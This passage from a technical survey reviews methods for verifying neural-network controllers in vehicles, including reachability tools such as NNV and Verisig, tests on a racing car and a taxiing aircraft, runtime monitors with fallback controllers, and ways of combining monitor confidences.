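If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, a vehicle that begins in any of the starting states stays safe for the period that the calculation covers. The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so most tools calculate somewhat larger ones that still include every state the vehicle can reach. A proof with these larger sets is valid, but if one of them contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive because the real vehicle may be unable to reach that state.

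The excess can grow quickly. With perfect perception, the vehicle above makes a correction of 0.2e. If e is between −1 and 1, the correction is between −0.2 and 0.2. A tool that stores only these two ranges must allow for an offset of 1 meter together with a correction of −0.2, which makes the next offset 1.2 meters. After ten steps it would allow offsets of more than 6 meters, although the real vehicle would be within 11 centimeters of the line.

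Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, describe a tool from Vanderbilt University that avoids this problem by expressing every quantity in terms of the same few variables. In the example, e = α, where α is between −1 and 1. The correction is then 0.2α and the new offset 0.8α, so the range shrinks as it should. The general form, called a star set, contains all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

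where c and the v's are fixed vectors and the α's satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple function to each result. Multiplication and addition turn one star set into another exactly, but the function is harder to handle. In many networks it is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If a neuron's input could be either negative or positive, NNV can split the star set in two, one for each case. This is exact, but every such neuron can double the number of sets. NNV can instead cover both cases with a single, larger set.

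Tran and colleagues compared the exact and approximate methods on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. For one safety property, the exact method determined whether the property held for all 45 networks in 23 minutes. The approximate method took 52 seconds but reached an answer for only 29.

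These results are about networks on their own. To test a closed loop, the group trained a network with five layers of 20 neurons to control a car that follows another car. The car in front brakes hard, and for the next 5 seconds the follower has to keep a distance of at least 10 meters plus 1.4 seconds of travel at its own speed. The test covered six ranges for the front car's initial speed, from 24 to 30 meters per second. With a linear model of the cars' motion, NNV proved the follower safe in the three ranges above 27 meters per second and found it unsafe in the other three. The six calculations took 84 seconds in total.

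The group then added a small friction term to the model, and the follower became unsafe in all six ranges. At 30 meters per second, this term lowers a car's eventual acceleration by 0.045 meters per second squared, about half the effect of a 1% slope. Tran and colleagues attribute the result to training on the model without friction, and warn that a simulator will always differ from the real vehicle. The original proof was correct for the linear model, but premise 5 would not have held on a real road, which has friction and slopes.

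Vanderbilt belonged to the Assured Autonomy team that worked on the undersea vehicle, so DARPA probably supported this work.

### Verisig

The University of Pennsylvania was on the same team. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) describes the university's tool and acknowledges a DARPA contract without naming the program, which was very probably Assured Autonomy.

Verisig translates the network into a hybrid system, the kind of model engineers often use for vehicles. A hybrid system has several modes, each with its own differential equations. For example, a room's temperature follows one equation when the heating is on and another when it is off. Mature tools already existed for calculating the reachable states of hybrid systems.

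The translation uses a property of the sigmoid, another common function in neural networks:

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here e is the mathematical constant, not the vehicle's offset. The slope of σ at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). For a fixed input x, the function g(t) = σ(tx) starts at 0.5 when t = 0, changes at the rate x·g·(1 − g), and reaches σ(x), the neuron's output, when t = 1. For example, if the input is 2, g starts at 0.5, grows at the rate 2g(1 − g) and reaches about 0.88. The variable t measures progress through this calculation, not time on the road.

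Verisig turns each layer of the network into one mode, in which all the layer's neurons change together. Their values at the end of the mode determine the inputs to the next layer. Verisig then joins these modes to the vehicle's hybrid system, and an existing tool, Flow*, calculates which states the combined system can reach.

Ivanov and colleagues first tried this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. The usual criterion for success is an average reward of at least 90 over 100 attempts. Using Verisig, they proved a reward of at least 90 from every starting point except those in the leftmost twentieth of the range. There they found a starting point from which the car scored only 88, a weakness that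 an average could hide. They split the range into pieces for verification, and most pieces took 8 to 24 minutes each.

In a second test, a network steered a quadcopter along a planned path past obstacles. Verisig proved that if the quadcopter starts within 5 centimeters of the path in each horizontal direction, it never strays more than 32 centimeters from it, which is close enough to miss the obstacles. The proof took about seven and a half hours of computing. Like the Mountain Car proof, it applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, not to a physical vehicle.

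### A racing car in a hallway

The group then applied its tool to hardware. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained networks to steer a small racing car, the F1/10, through a hallway with right-angled turns. The car's only sensor was a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The car drove at up to about 2.4 meters per second, and the network chose a new steering angle ten times a second. They claimed that a car starting anywhere within a 20-centimeter range in the middle of the hallway would stay at least 30 centimeters from the walls for 7 seconds, enough time for one turn. The paper names no funder.

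The group trained the networks in simulation, rewarding them for every step without a crash and penalizing sharp steering on the straight sections. It added the penalty partly because networks that steer smoothly are easier to verify.

A full lidar scan has 1,081 rays. The group started with 21 and trained twelve networks, each with two layers of 64 or 128 neurons. Verisig completed the proof for seven of them. For one network with 41 rays, the group divided the starting range into 100 pieces, and Verisig completed the proof for 98 of them. Each piece took more than three hours on average, for a total of about two weeks of processor time. Verisig failed on a larger 41-ray network and on both networks that the group tried with 61 rays.

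Only about 10% of the time went into the networks, and most of the rest went into predicting what the lidar would measure. If the car's position is uncertain, a ray that points near a corner could hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both possibilities. Rays almost parallel to a wall are also hard to predict. If the wall is 0.75 meters away, a ray at 10 degrees to it measures 4.3 meters, and turning the car by one degree can change this to 4.8.

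The group then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as in the model. Some surfaces in the hallway reflected the laser, and a reflected ray registers as open space. The group ran each of the twelve 21-ray networks ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. DDPG and TD3 in the table are training algorithms.

| Networks (three of each) | Proofs completed | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
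|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer | 2 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer | 0 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer | 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer | 2 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

In the covered hallway, the seven networks with complete proofs avoided a crash in 64 of 70 runs, and the five without proofs did so in 45 of 50. These rates are almost the same, so they don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that the proofs correlated strongly with safe behavior there. The similarity isn't surprising, because a missing proof doesn't mean that a network is unsafe. But a proved network should not have crashed at all, and these crashed six times, which the group blames on lidar faults that it could not eliminate.

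In the uncovered hallway, the two DDPG networks with complete proofs crashed in 18 of 20 runs. The training algorithm predicted safety there much better than the proof did. The difficulty of the proof also helped predict safety. Verisig had to split the starting range into smaller pieces for these two networks than for the TD3 networks, a sign that small changes in their inputs had large effects on their steering.

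When the group removed five random rays near the corner in simulation, one of the two DDPG networks avoided a crash in only 24% of runs. Engineers could therefore have predicted the failure, but only once they knew about the fault. The group tried and failed to train a network that tolerates missing rays.

Galois' *Assured Learning*, from another Assured Autonomy project, describes a plan to train networks using abstract interpretation, which calculates bounds on a program's behavior, so that the resulting network would be provably correct. It reports no results.

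Compositional reasoning might help verify long drives. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using the structure of the hallway in an assume-guarantee argument. If a car that enters any turn within a certain range of positions always leaves it within the same range, a proof about one turn would cover any number of turns. The lidar model would still have to be accurate.

### When the network reads images

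The racing car's lidar was hard to model, but geometry determines what each ray should measure from a given position. There is no similar formula for a camera image, so step 2 of the calculation has no set of inputs to start from.

One response is to write contracts only for inputs where the network's behavior can be proved. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) outlines this approach. The method groups similar inputs that have the same correct answer and draws a region around each group. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives that answer everywhere in the region. In a test on ACAS Xu with about 2.7 million inputs, the method found 125 regions where the network was always right and 52 where it never gave a particular wrong answer.

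They use the example of a car that has to stop within 3 seconds of seeing a red light to explain how such regions would fit into a larger argument. One contract guarantees that the car stops within 3 seconds whenever the network outputs "red". Another guarantees that the network outputs "red" for every image in certain regions around known pictures of red lights. Together, the contracts guarantee that the car stops in time only when the camera's image lies in one of those regions. This is conditional evidence in DARPA's sense, so the car needs a fail-safe response for any other image.

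This is more promising for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, than for a camera. Photographing a traffic light from a slightly different angle can change most of the pixels, so the new image may be far outside every region. In a later paper, Păsăreanu and other colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 proposal left open how to relate such contracts to claims about the whole system.

That later work is about Boeing's taxiing aircraft, which became a common test case for this problem. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a version in which a 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates position and heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the centerline and 35 degrees of the correct heading.

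### Searching for failures with VerifAI

Engineers can run the whole system in a simulator to look for failures, which requires no contract for the network. One tool for this is VerifAI, the Berkeley toolkit from the program's taxiing demonstration. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) report in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* how they and Boeing used it on an earlier version of the taxiing system.

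A program in Scenic, a language for defining random scenes, described the possible runway conditions. VerifAI chose conditions from this description and ran each one in the X-Plane flight simulator, with the real network steering the aircraft. Under some conditions the aircraft strayed far from the centerline, and in some cases it left the runway.

Fremont and colleagues then sorted the failures into distinct types and ran specialized tests to confirm the cause of each. They used these findings to retrain the network, which eliminated several types of failure and improved the performance of the whole closed loop.

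The search tested the complete system, including the network's response to pictures, which no proof about TaxiNet has covered. But it could find failures only under conditions that the scene descriptions included and the simulator could draw. It is also unclear how many failure types remained after "several" were eliminated. Even a search that finds no failures doesn't give an engineer a bound on d for a proof like the one about the vehicle and its line.

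### Probabilities of perception errors

A simple substitute for a bound is to measure how often the network makes each kind of error. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into three strips, with the center strip reaching 2.7 meters to either side of the centerline. They also divided the heading into left, straight and right, with "straight" meaning within about 11.7 degrees. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from their industrial partner and counted its estimates:

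| Actual state | Estimate: left | Estimate: center or straight | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position: left | 31.9% | 68.1% | 0% |
| Position: center | 0.2% | 96.2% | 3.6% |
| Position: right | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Heading: left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Heading: straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Heading: right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages can replace the camera and the network in a model of the whole aircraft. At each step, the model picks an estimate at random according to the table, the controller commands the aircraft to turn left, turn right or go straight, and the aircraft moves. A tool called PRISM can calculate the probability that the aircraft does something unsafe within a given number of steps.

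In the model, the network's accuracy is a poor guide to the aircraft's safety. When the aircraft is in the left strip and heading left, only a right turn is safe. The network reports the wrong strip 68% of the time, but it nearly always gets the heading right, and the controller turns right if the aircraft seems to be heading left in either the left or the center strip. According to the table, the controller gives the correct command 97% of the time. In the mirror-image situation on the right, the network is more accurate about the strip but much less accurate about the heading, and the controller gives an unsafe command 26% of the time.

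These figures describe a very coarse model, in which a single turn moves the aircraft into the next strip. They also depend on the assumptions that the images represent what the aircraft will encounter and that errors at successive steps are independent.

The vehicle from the beginning of the section illustrates why independence matters. Suppose it has to stay within 2 meters of its line. At e = 1, a single error of −5 meters takes it to 1.8 meters, which is safe, but a second such error takes it to 2.44. If 1% of images cause this error independently, two in a row occur about once in 10,000 pairs of images. If the cause is a shadow that lasts for many images, an error on one image is usually followed by an error on the next, and the rate is closer to once in 100 pairs.

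### Generated images

Another approach keeps the perception network in the proof but replaces the camera with a second network, called a generator. Researchers train the generator to turn the aircraft's position, its heading and a few random numbers into a realistic picture. They then connect the two networks and treat them as one. The combined network takes only a handful of numbers as input, so a tool that calculates reachable states may be able to handle it.

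Păsăreanu and colleagues cite *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* by Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) and object that it provides no guarantees. The objection is fair if the guarantees are meant to apply to a real aircraft. A proof of this kind can hold for every image the generator can produce, but nobody can prove that the generator produces everything the camera might see. If it cannot produce an image of a puddle on the centerline, the proof does not cover that case. The method moves the problem of defining the network's inputs into the generator, where engineers can at least compare sample images with real ones.

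### An assumption derived from the rest of the aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues' own method reverses the question. They don't ask what the network guarantees, but what the rest of the aircraft needs from it. Their model contains only the controller and the aircraft's motion, and an algorithm derives the assumption:

1. Let the network's estimate take any value at every step, however wrong.
2. Mark as an error every state in which the aircraft is off the taxiway or has turned too far.
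3. Also mark every state from which the aircraft would reach an error before the next estimate arrives, since no network could prevent it.
4. Group together all runs with the same sequence of estimates. If any run in a group can reach an error, that sequence is unsafe.
5. Keep the remaining sequences as the assumption.

The result is the weakest assumption about the network that guarantees the modeled aircraft's safety, so any network that violates it can lead to an error. The aircraft model then has a contract of the usual form, which assumes a safe sequence of estimates and guarantees that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

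For example, suppose the aircraft is in the center strip and heading straight. Any single estimate is safe, because even a needless turn leaves the aircraft on the taxiway. But if the estimate triggers a right turn, the aircraft will be in the right strip, heading right, and only a left turn is then safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine combinations of strip and heading, so the next estimate must be one of those three.

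The permitted error therefore depends on where the aircraft is, and the same is true of the vehicle following its line. With a limit of 2 meters, the vehicle can tolerate any error down to −6 meters at e = 1, but only −2.8 meters at e = 1.8. A fixed bound on d, such as 1 meter, is easier to state but stricter than necessary.

This helps with testing. An engineer would normally count an estimate as correct only if it matches the aircraft's actual strip and heading. When the aircraft is in the right-hand strip and heading right, TaxiNet's estimate matches about 31% of the time, according to the error table. But it is one of the three safe estimates 74% of the time, which is what matters for staying on the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues say their industrial partner uses such conditions to work out requirements for the network. They also suggest using them in training, where a network might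 learn better if it did not have to be exactly correct.

When the taxiway was divided into 101 strips instead of three, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states. The algorithm still took only 82 seconds on a laptop to derive the assumption, which had 301 states. The size of the network doesn't affect the amount of computation, because the network isn't part of the calculation.

The remaining step is to show that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues think proving this is infeasible, so they propose checking the assumption while the aircraft is moving. A small program would follow the sequence of estimates and abort as soon as one is unsafe.

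In the three-strip model, this program has seven states, one for each combination of strip and heading that the aircraft can reach. It can track the aircraft because only the estimates are uncertain in the model. The starting position is given, and each estimate determines a command, which determines where the aircraft goes next. The program therefore uses a kind of dead reckoning, tracking position from known movements. If a gust of wind pushes the real aircraft into the next strip, the program's record is wrong, and it could allow a command that takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The guarantee covers any error in perception but assumes that the model of motion is correct.

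The program could also interrupt the aircraft often. Using PRISM, Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as a run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. With the error table above, the chance of an abort is already about 8% by the second command. A guarantee that depends on stopping the aircraft so often has little practical use, so the network's accuracy still matters. The paper names no funder, though Boeing and researchers based at NASA Ames also worked together in Assured Autonomy.

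### What the tools handle in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools now accept many more kinds of network. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of Vanderbilt's tool, which can analyze networks that classify videos, interpret medical scans or predict flows in a power grid, but this version accepts no additional vehicle models. The growth has been mainly in proofs about networks on their own, which are also the subject of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). NNV's entry in the competition uses exact or approximate calculations depending on the size of the network and its inputs.

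NNV3 can now check a whole range of network weights at once, which bears on premise 4, that the loaded image matches the model. Engineers often round a network's weights so that it runs faster on a small processor, and the vehicle then runs a slightly different network from the one in the proof. Tumlin and colleagues tested the feature on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, allowing each weight in one layer to change by as much as 8-bit rounding could change it. NNV3 proved that the network's answer would stay correct for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method, and could not decide the other 31. NNV3 can't yet model the rounded arithmetic that such a processor performs, and the computation required rises steeply when several layers change together.

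For networks too large for exact analysis, NNV3 offers a statistical mode. It runs the network on random samples from a set of inputs and calculates a range that should contain the output for a new sample with a stated probability, such as 99%. This works for a network of any design, and the group has used it on large networks that analyze lung X-rays. The probability applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the samples. It may not hold for images affected by real weather, or when an attacker searches for inputs whose outputs fall outside the range.

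A different method has also extended the length of time that proofs cover. The cruise-control proof covered 5 seconds and the racing-car proof covered 7. The 2025 proof by Prebet and colleagues about a highway car holds however long the car drives, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. It covers a single lane with other cars ahead or behind.

The proof avoids the computation needed to follow the network step by step because, like Carnegie Mellon's collision theorem in HACMS, it is about a set of permitted decisions. A runtime monitor or a separate proof must still establish that the network stays within that set. While preparing the proof, Prebet and colleagues found that the written specification of the problem was inconsistent with the simulator for training the network. After trying to fix the inconsistencies, they still found numerous counterexamples that pointed to problems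 in the training environment.

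## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Proofs about vehicles steered by neural networks depend on conditions that nobody can guarantee in advance, such as a limit on perception error or a known amount of friction. A runtime monitor checks these conditions while the vehicle is moving. If a check fails, a fallback controller that does not depend on that condition takes over.

A runtime monitor changes the claim that engineers have to prove. Without one, the guarantee that the vehicle stays within 1 meter of a straight line depends on its perception error never exceeding 1 meter. With a monitor, the claim is that at every moment either the error is within 1 meter or the fallback has taken over early enough to keep the vehicle safe. Engineers then have to show that the monitor and fallback work, rather than that the network is always accurate. This is easier only if the monitor and fallback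 are simpler than the network. The HACMS geofence was an early example of this approach.

### Component, monitor, switch and fallback

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. It goes back to the Simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple trusted controller protects a more capable one. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain how an industry standard for unmanned aircraft defines the parts:

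- The *complex function* is the part that engineers cannot assure by ordinary means, here the learned component.
- The *safety monitor* continuously checks the component's output, the behavior of the whole vehicle, or both.
- The *recovery function* is the fallback controller.
- The *switch* passes on either the component's command or the fallback's.

The monitor, switch and fallback need the level of assurance that the learned component's task would otherwise require. If a steering error could destroy the aircraft, all three need the highest level of assurance. The fallback may perform the mission badly, or not at all, as long as it keeps the aircraft safe. The standard also requires a monitor that can detect the learned component's misbehavior, and a fallback that can respond, for every condition in which the component operates. Where either is missing, engineers have to add it or forbid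 operation in that condition.

The argument has four premises of its own:

- *The monitor detects the problem in time.* Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 meters per second, points 5 degrees away from the runway's direction and brakes at 2 meters per second squared. It drifts 2.2 meters sideways while stopping, plus 0.9 meters if the monitor and brakes take a second to react. If the monitor's position estimate can also be wrong by 1 meter, it has to order a stop at least 4.1 meters from the edge.
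- *The fallback is safe from the state at handover.* Stopping usually works on a taxiway. During takeoff, an aircraft soon reaches a speed at which too little runway remains for stopping, and in the air it needs a different fallback altogether.
- *The switch is correct.* It has to pass on exactly one command and must not flip rapidly between the two controllers. Several monitors can also make conflicting demands. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines a neural network that flies in formation with protection against both collisions and leaving a permitted area. Near the boundary, the turn that avoids another aircraft might cross the fence, so designers have to decide in advance which protection has priority.
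- *The monitor does not fail together with the learned component.* If both depend on one camera, a dirty lens can mislead both.

Runtime assurance does not require knowing how the complex function works, so that function can be a human pilot. The US military's Auto GCAS takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying neural network controllers. Auto GCAS has an advantage over a camera-based system because its monitor compares the aircraft's state with the terrain, and neither depends on the pilot's eyesight.

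### The taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace applied the architecture to Boeing's taxiing system, working with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains the motivation for the architecture. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires evidence that software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Testers usually measure how much of the code their tests run and investigate the rest. This method is of little use for a neural network, because nearly every input runs nearly all its code, and no line of the code corresponds to a particular requirement.

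Cofer lists four things that a monitor can watch. The examples and gaps in this table are illustrations:

| What the monitor watches | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The component's inputs | The picture is unlike the training pictures | An ordinary picture that the network gets wrong |
| Its internal state | Neuron activity resembles that in earlier errors | An error with ordinary activity |
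| Its outputs | The estimated position jumps 3 meters in a tenth of a second | A wrong estimate that changes smoothly |
| The state of the vehicle | GPS places the aircraft near the runway's edge | An error that has not yet moved the aircraft |

The last kind of monitor is closest to the safety claim, but it leaves the least time to react.

The Collins system estimated the aircraft's distance from the centerline in three ways that did not use the neural network. The preferred one added up velocity measurements from GPS. If GPS was unavailable or less accurate, a conventional vision program looked for the painted line. If neither was available, the system added up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector continually chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager commanded the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt.

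The aircraft could slow down to avoid unnecessary stops. In the example above, halving the speed cuts the necessary margin from 4.1 to 2.0 meters. Slowing down also gives the network's estimate time to improve and the monitors' results time to become more certain. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera's pictures resembled the training data, and its result could allow the aircraft to resume after an intervention.

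The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that they were correct. As in HACMS, it also used AGREE to check the architecture's contracts and Resolute to build the assurance case. The premise about the switch therefore had strong support.

To test the monitors, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning pictures and ran at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon pictures and ran at noon. Collins Aerospace published videos of the aircraft's behavior with the defect and with the monitors intervening. Neither Collins nor Cofer reports how many runs there were or how often the monitors raised false alarms or missed real problems. The closest figures come from simulations of a different monitor, the NASA Ames position model.

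The three estimates are also not fully independent. A constant velocity error of 0.05 meters per second becomes a position error of 3 meters after a minute, so the vision program periodically reset the GPS estimate. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 meters per second squared becomes a position error of 2.5 meters in ten seconds, so the inertial estimate started from the best GPS or vision estimate. If the vision program mistook the painted edge of the runway for the centerline, the error could carry over to the other two estimates. Choosing the estimate with the highest confidence would not help if the vision program had assigned high confidence to its mistake.

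Other work has tried to relate such monitors to regulatory requirements. Guidelines from EASA, the European aviation regulator, list many assurance objectives for machine learning. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) extends a statistical analysis tool to help meet these objectives for an aircraft that follows the centerline by camera.

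### A collision-avoidance network in flight

In the program's second phase, the Collins team worked on avoiding collisions between aircraft in flight. Cofer's design from September 2020 combined the learned component with a conventional avoidance function, a monitor and a contingency manager. It was meant to keep the required distance from another aircraft, provided that the other aircraft behaved as assumed.

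The team reported a flight test in September 2022 with two general aviation aircraft, in which a neural network computed the avoidance maneuvers. The network was small, with eight inputs and two layers of 64 neurons. It had learned from simulated encounters, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 meters of the other aircraft and a reward for returning to its route.

Researchers later searched the network for errors with Marabou, a tool that determines whether any input in a given range can produce a given output. They examined the case where the two aircraft are exactly 2,000 meters apart, flying at equal speed on nearly parallel courses. If the other aircraft is to the right and heading 1 degree further right, the network's aircraft can turn right by up to 1 degree without reducing the distance, but a larger turn brings the two closer. Marabou found that the network could make such unsafe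 turns for every direction of the other aircraft that the researchers tried. Of six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach, the network behaved as expected in only one.

These results concern single moments and do not establish that an actual flight would reach any of them. The researchers suspect that training rarely reached these moments, which would explain why the network had not learned to handle them. But the network had flown with these faults, which illustrates that a flight test can reveal little about a network's rare errors.

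A test flight may reveal even less about the monitor. If the network makes no mistake during the flight, engineers learn only whether the monitor raises false alarms. The deliberate defect in the taxiing demonstration was useful because it gave the monitor something to detect. Even if a monitor caught 30 out of 30 dangerous encounters, it could still miss nearly 10% of such encounters in the long run, at 95% confidence.

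### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers can choose the rate of false alarms in familiar conditions. If they score 1,000 new pictures from those conditions and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, about 1% of further pictures will cause a false alarm. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would then cause one every ten seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row before responding would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

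Engineers cannot choose the rate of missed alarms in the same way, because it depends on which unfamiliar conditions the vehicle encounters. An unfamiliar input is also not necessarily dangerous, since the network may handle some unfamiliar images well and some familiar ones badly.

Vanderbilt University worked on this problem for the program's undersea vehicle. The group's BlueROV2 follows pipelines on the seafloor while avoiding plants and rocks, according to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024). In *DARPA Assured Autonomy*, Vardhan lists a detector based on random cut forests among his contributions. A random cut forest is a set of many decision trees that split the data at random values. A point unlike the rest usually ends up alone after few splits, so it stands out even if no one has defined "unusual" in advance. Neither Vardhan's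 summary nor DARPA's account of the undersea trial gives rates of false or missed alarms.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Detecting an unfamiliar input does not tell an engineer whether a proof still applies. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, start from the proof instead. Their method, from the University of Pennsylvania, has three steps:

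1. Prove that the closed loop is safe under explicit assumptions.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and call this estimate the monitor's confidence.
3. Combine the confidences into one confidence that the proof applies.

They tested the method on a simulated undersea vehicle that follows a pipeline, a test problem from Assured Autonomy. A neural network steers the vehicle, which approaches the pipeline at an angle and has to turn sharply to stay between 10 and 50 meters from it for the next 30 seconds. The proof assumes that the vehicle's position and heading are in a region where verification succeeded, and that its motion and sensor measurements match the model.

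The monitor for position and heading keeps many guesses about where the vehicle is, updates them with each measurement, and reports the share that fall in the verified region. The monitor for the model tests whether any allowed setting of the model's parameters fits the last four observations. HRL Laboratories' monitor on the Army's off-road vehicle had a similar purpose. According to DARPA, it measured how far the vehicle departed from the mathematical model.

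Suppose the monitors report confidences of 0.95 and 0.90. If the two assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Without independence, the probability can be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.90. It is 0.85 if the assumptions never fail at the same time, because their failure probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10 then add up to 0.15. It is 0.90 if the position assumption fails only when the model assumption does.

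Ruchkin and colleagues say that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless they have a common cause of failure. For assumptions that must all hold, this seems backwards, because when failures coincide, all the assumptions hold more of the time. Common causes are dangerous when one of two assumptions is enough, as with a backup sensor. If two sensors work 95% and 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99.5% of the time. If the better one fails only when the other does, that figure drops to 95%, so both are ten times as likely to be down at once.

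The number of assumptions matters more to the first calculation than their independence. DARPA's illustrative goal for the end of the program was 1,000 items of conditional evidence. If a claim needed all of them and each held with probability 0.999, all would hold with probability 0.37 under independence. Without independence, the guaranteed minimum would be zero. A guarantee of 0.99 would require a probability of 0.99999 for each.

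### Errors in the confidence itself

The numbers 0.95 and 0.90 are useful only if the monitors are calibrated, meaning that an assumption holds in 90% of the cases where its monitor reports 0.90. Ruchkin and colleagues improve calibration by adjusting each monitor's output to fit past cases with known outcomes. They measure overconfidence separately because a missed alarm is worse than a false one.

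The guarantee for the product rule allows for imperfect monitors. A product of probabilities cannot exceed any of its factors, so if the combined confidence is 0.855, each monitor reported at least 0.855. If each can be wrong by up to 0.05, each assumption holds with probability at least 0.805. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability at least 0.805², or about 0.65. This bound is loose, but it uses only the combined confidence and the size of the errors.

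The undersea simulation ran 194 times and gave the vehicle a 33% chance of a stuck fin, which limited how fast it could turn. The table shows how well different methods predicted whether the vehicle would stay safe. "Ranking" is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. "Largest overestimate" is the most by which confidence exceeded the actual frequency of safety in any of ten ranges of confidence, so a negative value means the method didn't overestimate in any range.

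| Method | Ranking | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Position and heading monitor alone | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product of the two | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Square of the product | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Formula fitted to data from both monitors together | 0.83 | 0.14 |

Combining the monitors hardly improved the ranking over the better single monitor, but it reduced overconfidence considerably. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence but often made the confidences far too low. The results do not include false-alarm and missed-alarm rates for any threshold. An engineer would need those rates to choose when the fallback takes over.

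The assumptions were well chosen. When they failed, the undersea vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so an alarm about them was almost always warranted. In a second test, on a version of Mountain Car with noisy sensors, the car stayed safe 18% of the time when the assumptions failed.

### From confidence to the chance of harm

If the assumptions imply safety, the vehicle is safe at least as often as they hold. Ruchkin and colleagues use this to prove that a monitor that overestimates the probability of the assumptions by at most e also overestimates the probability of safety by at most e. If the monitor's combined confidence is c, the chance of harm without a fallback is at most 1 − c + e. For c = 0.855 and the product's measured overestimate of 0.18, this bound is about 33%, which is far too high for a safety guarantee but might be a good reason to hand over to a fallback.

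The bound is meaningful in service only if "confidence" is a frequency in the conditions the vehicle will meet. A third of the simulated runs had a stuck fin, which is presumably a much larger share than in real operation. A monitor calibrated on those runs could give confidence values that are too low at sea, or too high when a fault occurs that the simulation left out. A neural network's own confidence score usually doesn't match the real frequency, and Ruchkin and colleagues call poor calibration a major issue for such networks.

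The bound also covers a limited period, which in the undersea test was the next 30 seconds. An hour contains 120 such periods, so with a 0.1% chance of harm in each, the chance of harm during the hour could reach 12%.

To show with 95% confidence that the vehicle is safe at least 99.99% of the time when the monitor reports 0.9999, engineers would need about 30,000 independent cases with no failures. The undersea test had 194 runs, and the 3,880 moments it evaluated were not independent because many came from the same run.

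A fallback lowers the risk only if it works. Suppose that the assumptions fail in 15% of missions, the monitor misses 10% of these failures, and the fallback fails in 1% of the rest. The chance of harm per mission is then at most 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.135 × 0.01, or about 1.6%. Nearly all of this comes from failures the monitor misses, and the miss rate is the hardest number to measure because it depends on situations the engineers did not expect.

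Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using confidence as an early warning rather than as the final test of safety. They also propose monitoring the monitors' assumptions. The position monitor, for instance, uses the same model of the vehicle's motion that the other monitor is checking. Each added monitor also relies on assumptions, so engineers eventually have to accept an assumption that nothing checks.

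### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes runtime assurance on the VISTA F-16, a research jet, using control barrier functions to supervise a human pilot's commands. A control barrier function adjusts each command as little as necessary to keep the aircraft inside a safe region, rather than waiting for a violation and then switching controllers.

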